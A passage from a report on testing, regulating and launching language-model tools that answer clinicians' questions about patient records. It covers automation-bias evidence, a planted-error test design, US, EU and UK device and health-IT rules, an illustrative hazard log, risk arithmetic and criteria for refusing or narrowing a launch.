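When an answer omits a patient's penicillin allergy, the clinician has no link to open for it. Showing the allergies from the coded fields beside every answer would help in this case, whatever the model wrote, provided someone had entered the allergy there.

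A link can also lead to a genuine passage that supports a wrong answer. For the patient whose surgeon stopped apixaban, the answer "takes apixaban" could link to the earlier note recording that it was started. A doctor who followed the link would find the statement there and feel reassured.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how physicians react to sources that appear to support an answer. Forty-six physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin disease, then saw a model's answer with its sources. They rated whether each source supported the model's answer and could then change their own.

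Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. Most of the harm occurred when a source looked convincing:

| Physician's first answer | Model's answer | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 93 of 121 switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 switched |
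| Right | Wrong | 8 of 23 kept the right answer | 23 of 25 kept it |

When the model was wrong, physicians nearly always kept their own correct answer if no source seemed to support the model's, but usually abandoned it if one did. These results come from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomize the quality of the sources, so the cases with convincing sources may have been harder. The sources were also textbooks and guidelines instead of patient records, where it may be easier to see whether a passage supports a claim.

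The physicians in this study had to rate every source before they could continue, whereas clinicians on a ward don't have to open a link. Duke's published results do not include how often Scout's users opened a citation or an evidence card, so there is no basis for assuming that they usually did. Scout logs its users' activity, and a hospital with similar logs could count how often clinicians open at least one link before they act on an answer. It should report the rate for questions about allergies and anticoagulants separately, because clinicians may reasonably skip the link for a minor question.

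### A planted-error test

A hospital can plant known errors in simulated cases and measure how many its clinicians catch. Like the tests with synthetic patients, this test should run outside the live record. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a tutorial on testing AI for patient messages, recommends this separation.

Each case needs an invented chart, a question, a prepared answer and a decision for the clinician to make. The planted errors should include some that a link exposes and some that it does not. *One note in three*, which examined notes written by AI during consultations, found most of the serious errors in a few places, including allergies, medicines, and examinations that could not have taken place. It also advises checking for plans recorded as if someone had carried them out. The examples in this table could be part of such a test:

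| Planted error | What the link shows | Decision that shows the clinician missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine of 2.9 instead of 1.9 | The correct laboratory result | Cuts a drug dose more than necessary |
| Penicillin allergy left out | No link | Prescribes a penicillin |
| "Takes apixaban", although a later note stopped it | The old note that started it | Postpones a procedure unnecessarily |
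| "No anticoagulant in the last 48 hours", although the dose log shows enoxaparin | Recent notes that do not mention it | Goes ahead with a lumbar puncture |
| "CT scan done yesterday", although the doctor only planned it | The note that proposes the scan | Does not order the scan |

Every case should have a correct and a faulty version, and organizers should randomly assign each clinician one of the two. If clinicians make the wrong decision as often with the correct version as with the faulty one, the case was hard and the tool's answer made little difference. Some clinicians should work from the chart alone, because people also miss things when they search by hand. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used a similar randomized design with invented breast-imaging cases and suggests that the design lets institutions test clinicians and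 AI together before real use.

Organizers should tell participants that the tool can be wrong but not which answers are wrong, and should explain the planted errors afterward. The session can begin with several correct answers, as in the mammography experiment, because clinicians on the ward will see many correct answers before a wrong one. Perhaps one case in five should contain an error. Errors will be rarer in practice, so participants are likely to be more alert in the test than at work, and the test will probably overestimate how often clinicians catch errors.

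The main measure is the share of planted errors that do not affect the final decision. Asking clinicians to mark errors would make them search for mistakes, which is not how they normally read an answer. The hospital should also record the time spent, whether the clinician opened the link or the chart, and how often clinicians reject correct answers.

The same clinicians should also take the test under time pressure, using different cases, and a random half should do this timed session first. The time limit should match the time ward clinicians take between reading an answer and acting on it, and the organizers can add phone calls and other interruptions.

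Suppose 30 clinicians each see four planted errors in a session without a time limit and four in a session with one, for 120 chances per session to catch an error. If they catch 72 without the limit (60%) and 48 with it (40%), the 95% confidence intervals are about 51–68% and 32–49%. Intervals that account for each clinician contributing four results per session would be somewhat wider. A test of this size can reveal a large effect of time pressure but is too small to give a reliable catch rate for each type of error.

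The hospital can multiply the share of planted errors that clinicians miss by the error rate from its own test of the tool's answers. If 2% of answers to dangerous questions contain a major error and clinicians under pressure miss 60% of them, about 12 in every 1,000 such answers would mislead a clinician. This is a rough estimate, since real errors may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones.

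If clinicians miss most omissions even without a time limit, more training is unlikely to be enough, since physicians with 20 hours of training still followed wrong advice. The hospital should change what the screen shows, for example by always displaying allergies and the latest anticoagulant dose, and then repeat the test with new cases. The repeat test should also include clinicians who have used the tool for several months, because new users may check more carefully than they will later.

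## Which laws and accreditation rules apply

In the United States, whether a record query tool needs review from outside the hospital depends mainly on whether it is a medical device. Under federal law, software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, unless an exclusion applies. Device makers' general duties include registering with the FDA, following quality rules and reporting harm, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*. Many devices also need FDA clearance before they can be sold.

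The FDA applies the definition of a device to each function of a product, so the same chat box can count as a device when it answers one question and as ordinary software when it answers another.

### Software that Congress excluded

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers software that stores, transfers or displays electronic records equivalent to a paper chart. According to the FDA, this exclusion has three conditions. Health professionals or people they supervise must have created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records. The records must be part of software certified under the program of the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that sets standards for EHRs. The maker must not intend the software to interpret or analyze the records for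 diagnosis or treatment. The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* also covers a separate exclusion for software that transfers, stores or displays test results.

Language models do not fit neatly into these exclusions. A tool that repeats a laboratory value works much like a display screen, but one that chooses which of 200 notes matter is arguably analyzing them. It is also unclear whether a tool that a hospital builds itself and attaches to a certified EHR meets the certification condition.

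Another exclusion covers some software that supports clinical decisions. It has four criteria, and a function must meet all of them.

### The decision-support guidance, criterion by criterion

The FDA issued final guidance on the four criteria in 2022, revised it on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January. The current version is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The guidance does not bind companies, which may use another approach that satisfies the statute.

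Under **Criterion 1**, the software must not process medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing. Software that turns an instrument's electrical response into a potassium level is a device, but software that reads the finished result from the EHR can meet this criterion. In 2026 the FDA added that routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not form a pattern. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (FDA Law Blog, 2026) describes this as more a clarification than a real change. However, the FDA classes software that analyzes hourly heart rate and oxygen measurements for signs of deterioration as a device, even when the numbers come from the EHR. A clinician who asks a query tool "Is she getting worse?" could be requesting the same analysis.

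**Criterion 2** requires the software to work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and discharge summaries, or with reference material such as clinical guidelines. The FDA expects reference material to be verified and accurate, with no important omissions. A language model that answers from patterns it learned in training may be unable to cite such a source.

**Criterion 3** requires the software to support a professional's judgment without replacing it. A list of treatment options meets this criterion, but a single specific instruction does not. Under the main change in 2026, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. The FDA's examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier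 antibiotics.

**Criterion 4** requires that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so need not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that makers describe the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, and how they developed and tested it. The output should also flag missing or corrupted patient data. A tool that shows "no anticoagulant" without indicating that the request for medicines failed would not do this.

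Under criterion 4, the FDA does not exclude software for critical, time-sensitive decisions from the definition of a medical device, because the professional is unlikely to have time to check the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also cites automation bias. The 29 January correction to the guidance removed urgency from the explanation of criterion 3, so the FDA now considers urgency under criterion 4.

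The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the 2026 changes incremental. Others had wanted larger changes. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the 2022 version, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it imposed conditions without a basis in the statute and held back useful software. The statutory objection still has some force, since the four statutory criteria do not mention urgency. The FDA responds that a clinician who has no time to check will rely primarily on the software, whatever its maker intends.

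### Four requests to the same tool

The FDA's guidance has no example of a clinician asking a language model open-ended questions, so the classifications below are inferences from its closest examples.

| Request | Closest example from the FDA | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Show the last potassium result | A laboratory result displayed from an EHR | Not a device |
| Summarize this admission | Patient data reports and summaries | Unclear; probably not a device if the clinician can check the sources and has time |
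| List patients overdue for a test | Reminders that diabetic patients are due for a blood-sugar test | Probably not a device if the basis is visible |
| Say whether this patient should stop the drug | Several examples, on both sides of the line | Often a device, with enforcement discretion in some cases |

The potassium request is the easiest to classify because the FDA does not count software that only displays medical information as decision support. But if the tool also labels the level dangerous and recommends immediate treatment, it is interpreting the result for an urgent decision.

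The admission summary is a harder case. The FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries" among the functions that meet criterion 3, and a vendor can argue that a summary recommends nothing and that clinicians can check it against the chart. But the FDA's examples are limited tasks, such as collecting follow-up instructions for discharge papers. The opposing argument is that selecting facts from a long record is a form of analysis, and that a clinician cannot review the basis for leaving something out. Criterion 4 favors the opposing argument, because the FDA expects recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information".

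The FDA's overdue-test example uses the patient's diagnosis, the date of the last test, and practice guidelines. The pharmacist's warfarin list uses similar data, although the pharmacist chose the three-day interval. The list would be easier to defend if the tool showed the row counts behind it. The FDA treats software that detects life-threatening conditions such as sepsis as a device, and a tool that searched for dangerously high INRs and sent an alarm would be closer to that kind of software.

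For the fourth request, whether the FDA considers the software a device depends on the reply as well as the question. Software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, is not a device if it meets criterion 4. Software is a device if it estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning from the patient's symptoms, diagnosis and blood level, and then indicates an antidote.

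By the same reasoning, a query tool could list the options for an anticoagulant and show the relevant guideline without becoming a device. Telling the clinician to stop the drug is a specific instruction, which could make it one. The FDA might not enforce the device requirements if stopping were the only appropriate option, but a general chat tool cannot determine this before it answers. If the question came minutes before a lumbar puncture, the tool would probably also fail criterion 4.

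The criteria depend on a tool's intended purpose, so a vendor could argue that its tool is meant only for finding information. But clinicians already ask such tools for help with decisions, as at Saint-Luc, and the argument will be harder to sustain if the vendor lets its model answer those questions. The vendor would be in a stronger position if the tool returned the relevant facts without a verdict.

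Federal law exempts licensed practitioners from device registration when they make devices solely for use in their own practice. It is unclear whether a university hospital with thousands of users can rely on that exemption for tools it builds for itself.

### What certification required, and what HTI-5 removes

EHR vendors can have their software certified through ONC's program. Certification is voluntary, but the major vendors seek it because hospitals rely on it to take part in Medicare's interoperability programs. Certification covers specified functions of the software and does not establish that a language model's answers are correct.

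From January 2025, the program also required transparency about predictive decision-support tools. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes the 31 "source attributes" that vendors had to make available to users, including the tool's developer, funder, training data and known risks, how well it performed in validation, and how the vendor would monitor it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists out-of-scope uses among these attributes. For a query tool, that entry could have warned clinicians against asking whether to stop a drug.

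According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), these duties applied only to tools supplied as part of certified health IT. A vendor's built-in assistant could be covered if its output counted as a prediction, recommendation or analysis. A hospital's own tool, or a separate product that only connects to the EHR, might not be covered.

ONC's final rule, HTI-5, withdraws the requirements. *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office, gives the rule's publication date as 28 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, apart from a few amendments that follow on 1 January 2027. Until then, the old requirements remain in the regulations.

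The final version is narrower than the December 2025 proposal, which would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that ONC removed 14, revised seven and kept 39. ONC kept the requirements for usability and quality management but, as proposed, removed the source attributes and the vendors' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools.

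According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, ONC's reason was that the disclosures, often called "model cards", had no demonstrated clinical utility. ONC also cited the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors, was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations but was still studying the rule. The lack of demonstrated utility is a fair criticism of a display that busy clinicians may never open, but a weaker one of disclosure to the hospital, whose safety staff need the information before they can design a test.

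ONC also wants language models to connect to records more easily. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC looks forward to combining FHIR with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting applications to language models. It also plans to move FHIR connections "beyond read-only interactions", so tools that can now only read a chart may later be able to change it.

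### Accreditation and state law

The Joint Commission, a nonprofit that inspects hospitals, accredits most of those in the US. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its seven parts cover governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and staff training.

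The Joint Commission's AI guidance is voluntary and is not an accreditation standard, so a hospital does not lose accreditation merely for ignoring it. Existing standards still apply to care that involves a query tool. For example, staff must use at least two identifiers before giving a patient medicine, even if the tool found the chart by name alone. The guidance gives safety officers a recognized basis for asking a vendor for test results or asking managers for a monitoring budget.

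State laws mostly place duties on the clinician. The most directly relevant is Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025. It allows practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations based on the patient's record, but they must act within the scope of their license, review the records the AI creates, and tell patients they use it. The law would probably cover a doctor who asks a query tool whether a patient should stop a drug, but might not cover one who asks for the last potassium result.

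A second, broader Texas law, House Bill 149, took effect in January 2026. It requires providers to tell patients when they use an AI system in a health service or treatment, with extra time in emergencies. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics and hospitals to label messages to patients about clinical matters that were written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. None of these laws requires anyone to measure how often a tool is wrong, and a patient who learns that a doctor used AI still cannot tell whether its answer omitted an allergy.

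### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU device law does not cover software that only stores or communicates records or performs a "simple search", but it does cover software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. Such software is normally in class IIa or higher, which requires an assessment by an independent body. An EU hospital that builds a tool for its own use, as Saint-Luc did, may be exempt from many of the device-law requirements if it documents the tool's safety and justifies why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in devices that need an independent assessment, including risk management, logging and human oversight. Under the act's 2024 text, these duties start on 2 August 2027, and amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 put the date back to 2 August 2028.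 In December 2025 the Commission also proposed moving medical devices out of the part of the act that applies these duties directly. Hospitals signing contracts that run past 2027 should check the text in force.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies device rules that date from 2002. They cover software that its maker intends for a medical purpose, and they place much standalone software in class I, the lowest class. Makers of class I products declare their own compliance and register the products with the MHRA, without an independent assessment. NHS England's 2025 guidance on AI that drafts notes from consultations expects products that summarize with generative AI to have at least class I status, which suggests it might expect the same of tools that summarize charts. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required device makers to monitor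 their products after sale and report serious incidents. In September 2025, the MHRA also set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. NHS organizations must follow separate clinical-safety standards for health IT, whether or not the software is a device.

### The tools that no regulator reviews

Clinicians in the United States can therefore use many query tools that no regulator has reviewed for accuracy. These include tools that retrieve facts from a chart, tools that summarize it with links to the sources, and probably some that list treatment options. A hospital's own tool may not be reviewed even if it does more than this. After HTI-5 takes effect, an EHR vendor will be able to keep its certification without disclosing how it tested its assistant.

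There is a reasonable case against regulating these tools as medical devices. Many of the faults described in earlier sections were local, such as a stalled connection, an incomplete drug list or a menu left on the wrong setting, and an FDA review of the vendor's version would not have found them. Delaying the tools can also harm patients, since participants in Duke's trial produced less complete work when they searched the chart by hand. If the law treated every summary as a device, hospitals might go back to keyword search.

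The case against the exclusion rests mainly on criterion 4, which assumes that clinicians can review the basis for an answer. Physicians in one study missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts they read, and clinicians can't click through to a fact that an answer omits. Makers of non-device software don't have to report to MAUDE, so errors in these tools are also less likely to become public. Stanford and Duke could evaluate their own tools because they have research teams, but a small hospital that buys an assistant from its EHR vendor may have had only the vendor's disclosures, which ONC no longer requires.

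Review by a regulator would add more for summaries and drug advice than for a potassium result, which anyone can check against the laboratory screen. Errors in summaries and drug advice are hard to notice, and similar mistakes could recur at every hospital using the same product. A review before sale could at least require the vendor to report how often its tool omits allergies or gives a wrong instruction under standard conditions. A small hospital could then compare that figure with the results of its own test.

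Software that prepares actions would widen the gap. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of authority for clinical AI, from providing information to managing care on its own. They assign a level to each task and action within a workflow, so the same chat tool could be at the lowest level when it reports a potassium result and at a higher level when it answers a drug question. For query tools, the most important boundary is between advising a clinician and preparing an order that the clinician only has to confirm. Liu and Liu would require explicit, informed approval for each such order. Their scheme still needs independent evaluation, but it would give a hospital a clear point at which to repeat its safety review, when a read-only tool first drafts an order, such as one to stop a drug.

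## Deciding whether the tool is safe enough to launch

Many record query tools get no regulatory review for accuracy, so the hospital usually decides whether to launch one. Existing health-IT safety methods can help it decide. American hospitals assess their EHRs against the SAFER Guides, and England's National Health Service (NHS) has had safety standards for health IT since 2009. Both predate the use of language models to query records, so hospitals have to adapt them.

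### The SAFER Guides and the federal attestation

The Office of the National Coordinator (ONC) published the current SAFER Guides in January 2025. Each of the eight guides lists recommended practices, and staff rate on a five-point scale how fully the hospital has implemented each one. One guide, High Priority Practices, collects 16 recommendations from the other seven. In *SAFER Guides*, ONC suggests that most organizations start with this guide and the one on organizational responsibilities, which now also covers AI-enabled systems.

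Several guides deal with things a query tool depends on. The questions in the right-hand column below are adaptations, not ONC's wording.

| SAFER guide | Subject | Question about a query tool |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational Responsibilities | Who must do what to keep the EHR safe | Who can stop the launch? |
| System Management | Configuring, testing and maintaining the EHR and its connections | Does every approved kind of data reach the model in the live system? |
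| Patient Identification | Linking information to the correct person | Does each answer show whose chart it came from? |
| Test Results Reporting and Follow-Up | Communicating and managing test results | Does the tool find a result filed five minutes ago? |
| Contingency Planning | Periods when staff cannot use all or part of the EHR | Can staff find the last anticoagulant dose without the tool? |

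The guide on computerized orders and decision support would matter more if the tool began to draft orders.

CMS (2026), the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires hospitals in its Promoting Interoperability Program to assess themselves against all eight 2025 guides every calendar year. It expects them to fill in the checklist and worksheet at the start of each guide, then report yes or no. In 2023 CMS accepted either answer, but for 2026 the answer must be yes, according to Quality Reporting Center (2026). A hospital that misses the program's minimum requirements loses three-quarters of its annual increase in Medicare payment rates. The self-assessment stays compulsory in 2027 and 2028 but earns no points, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026).

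Answering "yes" on the attestation means only that staff completed the self-assessment. A hospital could rate itself poorly on every practice and still truthfully answer yes, so the attestation is not evidence that a query tool is safe. The completed worksheets are more useful, because a hospital that rates itself badly on patient identification or on testing its connections should expect the query tool to have the same weaknesses.

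### What the NHS asks of makers and hospitals

In England, the DCB0129 standard requires the maker of health IT to manage clinical risk and keep safety documents throughout development. The maker must also appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management who approves those documents. A second standard, DCB0160, requires the hospital that installs the software to assess and manage the risks of using it. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* states that both must do a risk assessment, so a hospital cannot rely on the maker's alone. A hospital in England that built its own query tool, as Stanford and Duke did, would have to meet both standards.

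The maker's evidence consists of the three documents that NHS England's *Clinical Safety* lists for suppliers. The risk management plan sets out who will do the safety work and how much risk is acceptable. The hazard log records how each hazard is detected, evaluated, mitigated and monitored, with dates or version numbers so that readers can trace changes. The safety case report presents the argument, based on this evidence, that the software is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

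For the lumbar puncture question, the hospital might claim in its safety case that a doctor who asks about anticoagulants will get either the right answer or a visible warning. The evidence would include the tests with synthetic patients and the planted-error test. If the hospital has tested only summaries, its safety case does not cover this question.

The current versions of both standards date from 2018. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, NHS bodies must "have regard to" them, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow a strict duty instead, including for IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future revisions to use these powers. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. NHS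 England plans to publish its response and a proposed approach before changing them.

The consultation followed 11 focus groups in 2025 with manufacturers, care providers and clinical safety officers. All the groups wanted the standards to stay mandatory and identified missing areas, including AI governance and complex interactions between systems. They also asked for better monitoring after launch. A supplier that meets the 2018 text may therefore not have dealt with the hazards of a language model.

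The NHS method suits a launch decision better than the SAFER Guides because it is used to assess one product before anyone uses that product, while the SAFER self-assessment covers the whole EHR and is done once a year. American hospitals are free to adopt the NHS method.

### A hazard log with five rows

The log below is for an invented hospital and has one row for each type of failure along the query's path. Severity uses Stanford's five levels, numbered from 1 (no harm) to 5 (death). Likelihood is how often the effect would occur with the control working, where 1 is less than once in ten years, 2 is once every few years, 3 is about once a year, 4 is monthly and 5 is weekly. All the scores are illustrative.

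| Failure and cause | Effect | Control | Severity | Likelihood | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong patient:** two patients share a name and the tool picks one | A doctor prescribes a drug to which the patient is allergic | Fixed code takes the patient from the open chart, and each answer shows name and date of birth | 5 | 2 | Head of EHR integration |
| **Missing data:** the request for the dose log times out | A false "no anticoagulant" leads to a bleed after a lumbar puncture | Fixed code lists failed requests and blocks a plain "no" | 4 | 3 | Lead interface engineer |
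| **Wrong database query:** the query drops patients who have never had an INR | A warfarin patient gets no test and bleeds | Analysts write and test the warfarin query in advance, and the tool prints row counts | 4 | 2 | Lead data analyst |
| **Faulty writing:** a summary leaves out a penicillin allergy | The next doctor prescribes penicillin | The screen always shows allergies from the coded fields | 5 | 2 | Chief pharmacist |
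| **Unchecked answer:** a hurried doctor accepts a creatinine of 2.9 instead of 1.9 | The patient gets too little of a drug | Each number links to its source, and doctors must open it before changing a dose | 3 | 4 | Head of department |

Many hospitals rank hazards by multiplying severity by likelihood. Here the missing-data and unchecked-answer rows both score 12, while the two rows that could end in death score 10, the same as a weekly annoyance with a severity of 2 would. The product alone is a poor guide to priorities, so the clinical safety officer should review every row with a severity of 5, whatever its total.

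The scores also depend on which controls the team assumes are in place. The NHS template for the log has columns for "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls", but people interpret these terms in very different ways, according to *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2026) by Safehand, which runs training courses on the standards. A hospital can avoid the confusion by scoring each hazard with and without the new control, and naming the control. If the likelihood of the bleed falls from 4 to 3 only because code blocks a plain "no", the team knows to repeat the test whenever someone changes that code.

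The owner of a safety control should be a named person who can delay the launch. When a control belongs to the vendor, its owner at the hospital needs a contract that obliges the vendor to repair it.

### From wrong answers to wrong decisions

A log entry such as "about once a year" should rest on some arithmetic. The numbers here are invented too. Suppose clinicians ask the tool 2,000 questions a week about anticoagulants and 1% of the answers are seriously wrong. That makes 20 wrong answers. If clinicians catch 80% of them, four remain, and if 10% of those change a patient's care, the result is 0.4 wrong treatment decisions a week, or about 21 a year:

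2,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 52 ≈ 21

If clinicians catch only 50% of the wrong answers instead of 80%, the total rises to 52 wrong decisions a year, because the share they miss rises from 20% to 50%. Many of these decisions would not harm the patient, and clinicians would have made some of them without the tool.

The next table changes one figure at a time and keeps the others at their starting values.

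| Figure | Starting value | Range tried | Wrong decisions a year | How well a hospital can know it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions a week | 2,000 | 1,500 to 2,500 | 16 to 26 | Well, from the tool's logs |
| Answers seriously wrong | 1% | 0.3% to 3% | 6 to 62 | Roughly, from a local test |
| Wrong answers caught | 80% | 90% down to 33% | 10 to 70 | Poorly, from simulated cases |
| Missed errors that change care | 10% | 2% to 50% | 4 to 104 | Very poorly, by following up individual answers |

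Doubling either of the first two figures or the last one doubles the result, so the uncertainty in each figure matters most. The share of missed errors that change care has the widest range, because learning what a clinician did after reading an answer takes a phone call or a chart review. The catch rate has the second-widest range. Its low value of 33% is roughly what physicians achieved on a different task, catching errors in draft messages to patients. The catch rate is also the figure a hospital can improve most before launch, for example by displaying the latest anticoagulant dose beside every answer.

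An average error rate can hide clusters of errors. Suppose all the wrong answers come from a connection that fails one day in a hundred and makes every answer that day wrong. The average is still 1%, but the hospital gets about 290 wrong answers on that day and none on the other 99. Testers who ran all their questions on a good day would find no errors.

### What a clean test still allows

As with the earlier tests, the tool could answer 300 questions without a serious error and still have a true error rate close to 1%, the rate that produces 21 wrong decisions a year in the anticoagulant example.

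To claim less than one wrong decision a year, with the other figures unchanged, the hospital would have to show that the error rate is below about 0.05%. That would take about 6,200 questions in a row without a serious error. This is manageable for this particular question, because a program can compare each answer with the dose log. The questions should concern different patients and run over several weeks, so that they include nights, weekends and software updates. Clinicians have to check summaries by hand, so testing 6,200 of them isn't feasible, and the hospital has to rely more on controls such as a permanent allergy display.

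Even 6,200 correct answers about anticoagulants are no evidence about allergies or implants.

### Choosing what goes live

The safest first version can read the record but not change it. A read-only tool cannot place a wrong order, but a clinician can still paste its answer into a note. The next doctor will then find that answer in the record, and the tool may later retrieve it as evidence. Hospitals should ask clinicians to mark text that came from the tool.

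Hospitals should approve the tool for particular uses, because the same system can do well at one task and badly at another. Before ChatEHR, Shah and colleagues ran two pilots that connected record data to language models. Summaries for doctors in an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable about two-thirds of the time, but draft shift summaries for nurses were usable only one-eighth of the time and needed much more work on the instructions and data. Both pilots were small, with 29 patients in the clinic and six nurses evaluating the shift summaries.

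An initial list of permitted uses might include finding facts and summarizing a chart, with links to the sources. The hospital could allow questions about anticoagulants before a procedure but require clinicians to check the dose log as well. It could limit population queries at first to templates that analysts have tested. A written list will not stop clinicians from asking for advice, so the software should respond to requests for a treatment decision with the relevant facts but no recommendation.

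Stanford tested summaries before launch because they were among the most common tasks. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that no set of benchmarks can anticipate every use of an open chat box. Choosing test questions by frequency is a reasonable way to estimate ordinary performance, but it leaves out rare questions where a wrong answer could kill a patient. The hospital needs to test those questions separately before adding them to the list.

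Before any clinician sees an answer, the hospital can run the tool silently. Software asks the tool prepared questions about live records and stores the answers for staff to check. For example, each evening it could ask about anticoagulants for every patient scheduled for a spinal procedure the next day. Sebin and Karaman Sebin include a silent test in their checks on an AI system's behavior. A silent test can expose faults that a test copy of the EHR would not have, such as a missing approval in the live connection, but it cannot show how clinicians react to the answers.

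A staged rollout limits how many people an undiscovered fault can affect. Stanford began its ChatEHR pilot in January 2025 with 15 users and had more than 150 by the end of the pilot in June. After executives reviewed the findings in August, the hospital opened the tool in September to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. Actual use grew more slowly because clinicians had to watch a training video first, and 1,075 had done so by the time of the first report. The pilot had about 3,000 chat sessions. If one session in 10,000 led to serious harm, the pilot would probably have included no cases, so each later stage also tests whether the tool is safe.

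Training is the weakest of these controls. Of 114 people who responded to Stanford's survey about the video, 99 said it had prepared them to use the tool. Their answers measure confidence, and physicians in the trial from Pakistan still followed wrong advice after being trained. A better session would have clinicians make a decision with a planted error on the screen, then show them what they missed. It should also teach them to use the data menu.

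The hospital also needs a fallback for when the tool is down. If only the language model fails, staff can return to the ordinary screens. Losing a data source is more dangerous because the tool may keep answering from incomplete data, so it should switch itself off when a vital source is missing. During the pilot, managers could turn the tool off for a shift and time how long staff take to find the last anticoagulant dose, since new staff who have always asked the tool may not know where the dose log is.

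### When to refuse

Before the test results arrive, the hospital should write down the conditions under which it would refuse to launch the tool. Otherwise almost any result can look acceptable to people who have spent a year building or buying it.

If the tool answers about the wrong patient with no sign that it was unsure, or gives a plain "no" when its request for the relevant data failed, the hospital should not launch it until someone has repaired the fault and repeated the test. The hospital should also refuse to launch if the vendor will not provide stored copies of the model's input, which staff need to investigate errors, if no one on duty at night can turn the tool off, or if a hazard with a severity of 5 has no owner.

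Other findings justify a narrower launch. Sebin and Karaman Sebin list holding deployment, restricting use and retesting among their example responses to a failed check. If the tool handles questions about one patient well but drops patients from lists, the hospital can launch it only for questions about one patient. If clinicians miss most omissions in the planted-error test, the hospital can allow searches for specific facts but withhold summaries until the screen shows allergies and anticoagulants separately.

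### The risk of not launching

Not launching the tool is also risky, because clinicians miss things when they search charts by hand, though it is hard to say how often. The best direct comparison is Duke's trial, in which clinicians' forms were less complete without Scout, but its average scores don't show what share of important facts clinicians missed with or without the tool. Other evidence is anecdotal, such as the outside cancer diagnosis that ChatEHR found during its pilot.

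To compare the tool with manual search, a hospital would need to know how often the tool is seriously wrong, how often clinicians catch those errors, and how often they get a serious fact wrong when searching by hand. In the invented example, 1% of answers are seriously wrong and clinicians catch 80% of those, so they believe a wrong answer to 0.2% of their questions. The tool is then safer than a manual search if clinicians working by hand would get a serious fact wrong more than once in 500 questions. If they catch only half of the tool's errors, the threshold is once in 200.

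A hospital can measure its own manual error rate by asking clinicians to answer the anticoagulant question by hand, in the time they normally have, for the 200 patients whose doses a pharmacist has confirmed. If they get six wrong, the rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%, and the tool would look safer by a wide margin. If they get none wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, so the comparison would be inconclusive.

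The comparison includes the time clinicians save. Shah and colleagues assume that each ChatEHR question saves 10 minutes of searching, or 50 hours a day at 300 questions. Duke measured a saving of 3.7 minutes per case. If each question saved that much, the total would be 18.5 hours a day, which is still substantial. The saved time benefits patients only if clinicians spend some of it on care or on checking answers.

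Equal error rates would not make the tool as safe as manual search. One doctor's mistake in a manual search doesn't affect a colleague's search, but a fault in the tool can give every ward the same wrong answer at once. This is a reason to require more of the tool than matching the average clinician's accuracy, and to keep the dose log check for the most dangerous questions even if the tool makes fewer errors.

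A staged rollout can also provide better evidence about the choice. If the hospital draws lots to decide which wards get the tool first, it can compare missed doses and delayed procedures on those wards with the numbers on wards that still search by hand. The comparison would not detect rare injuries, but it might show within a few months whether searches differ in completeness and time taken.

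## Monitoring, reporting and switching off after launch

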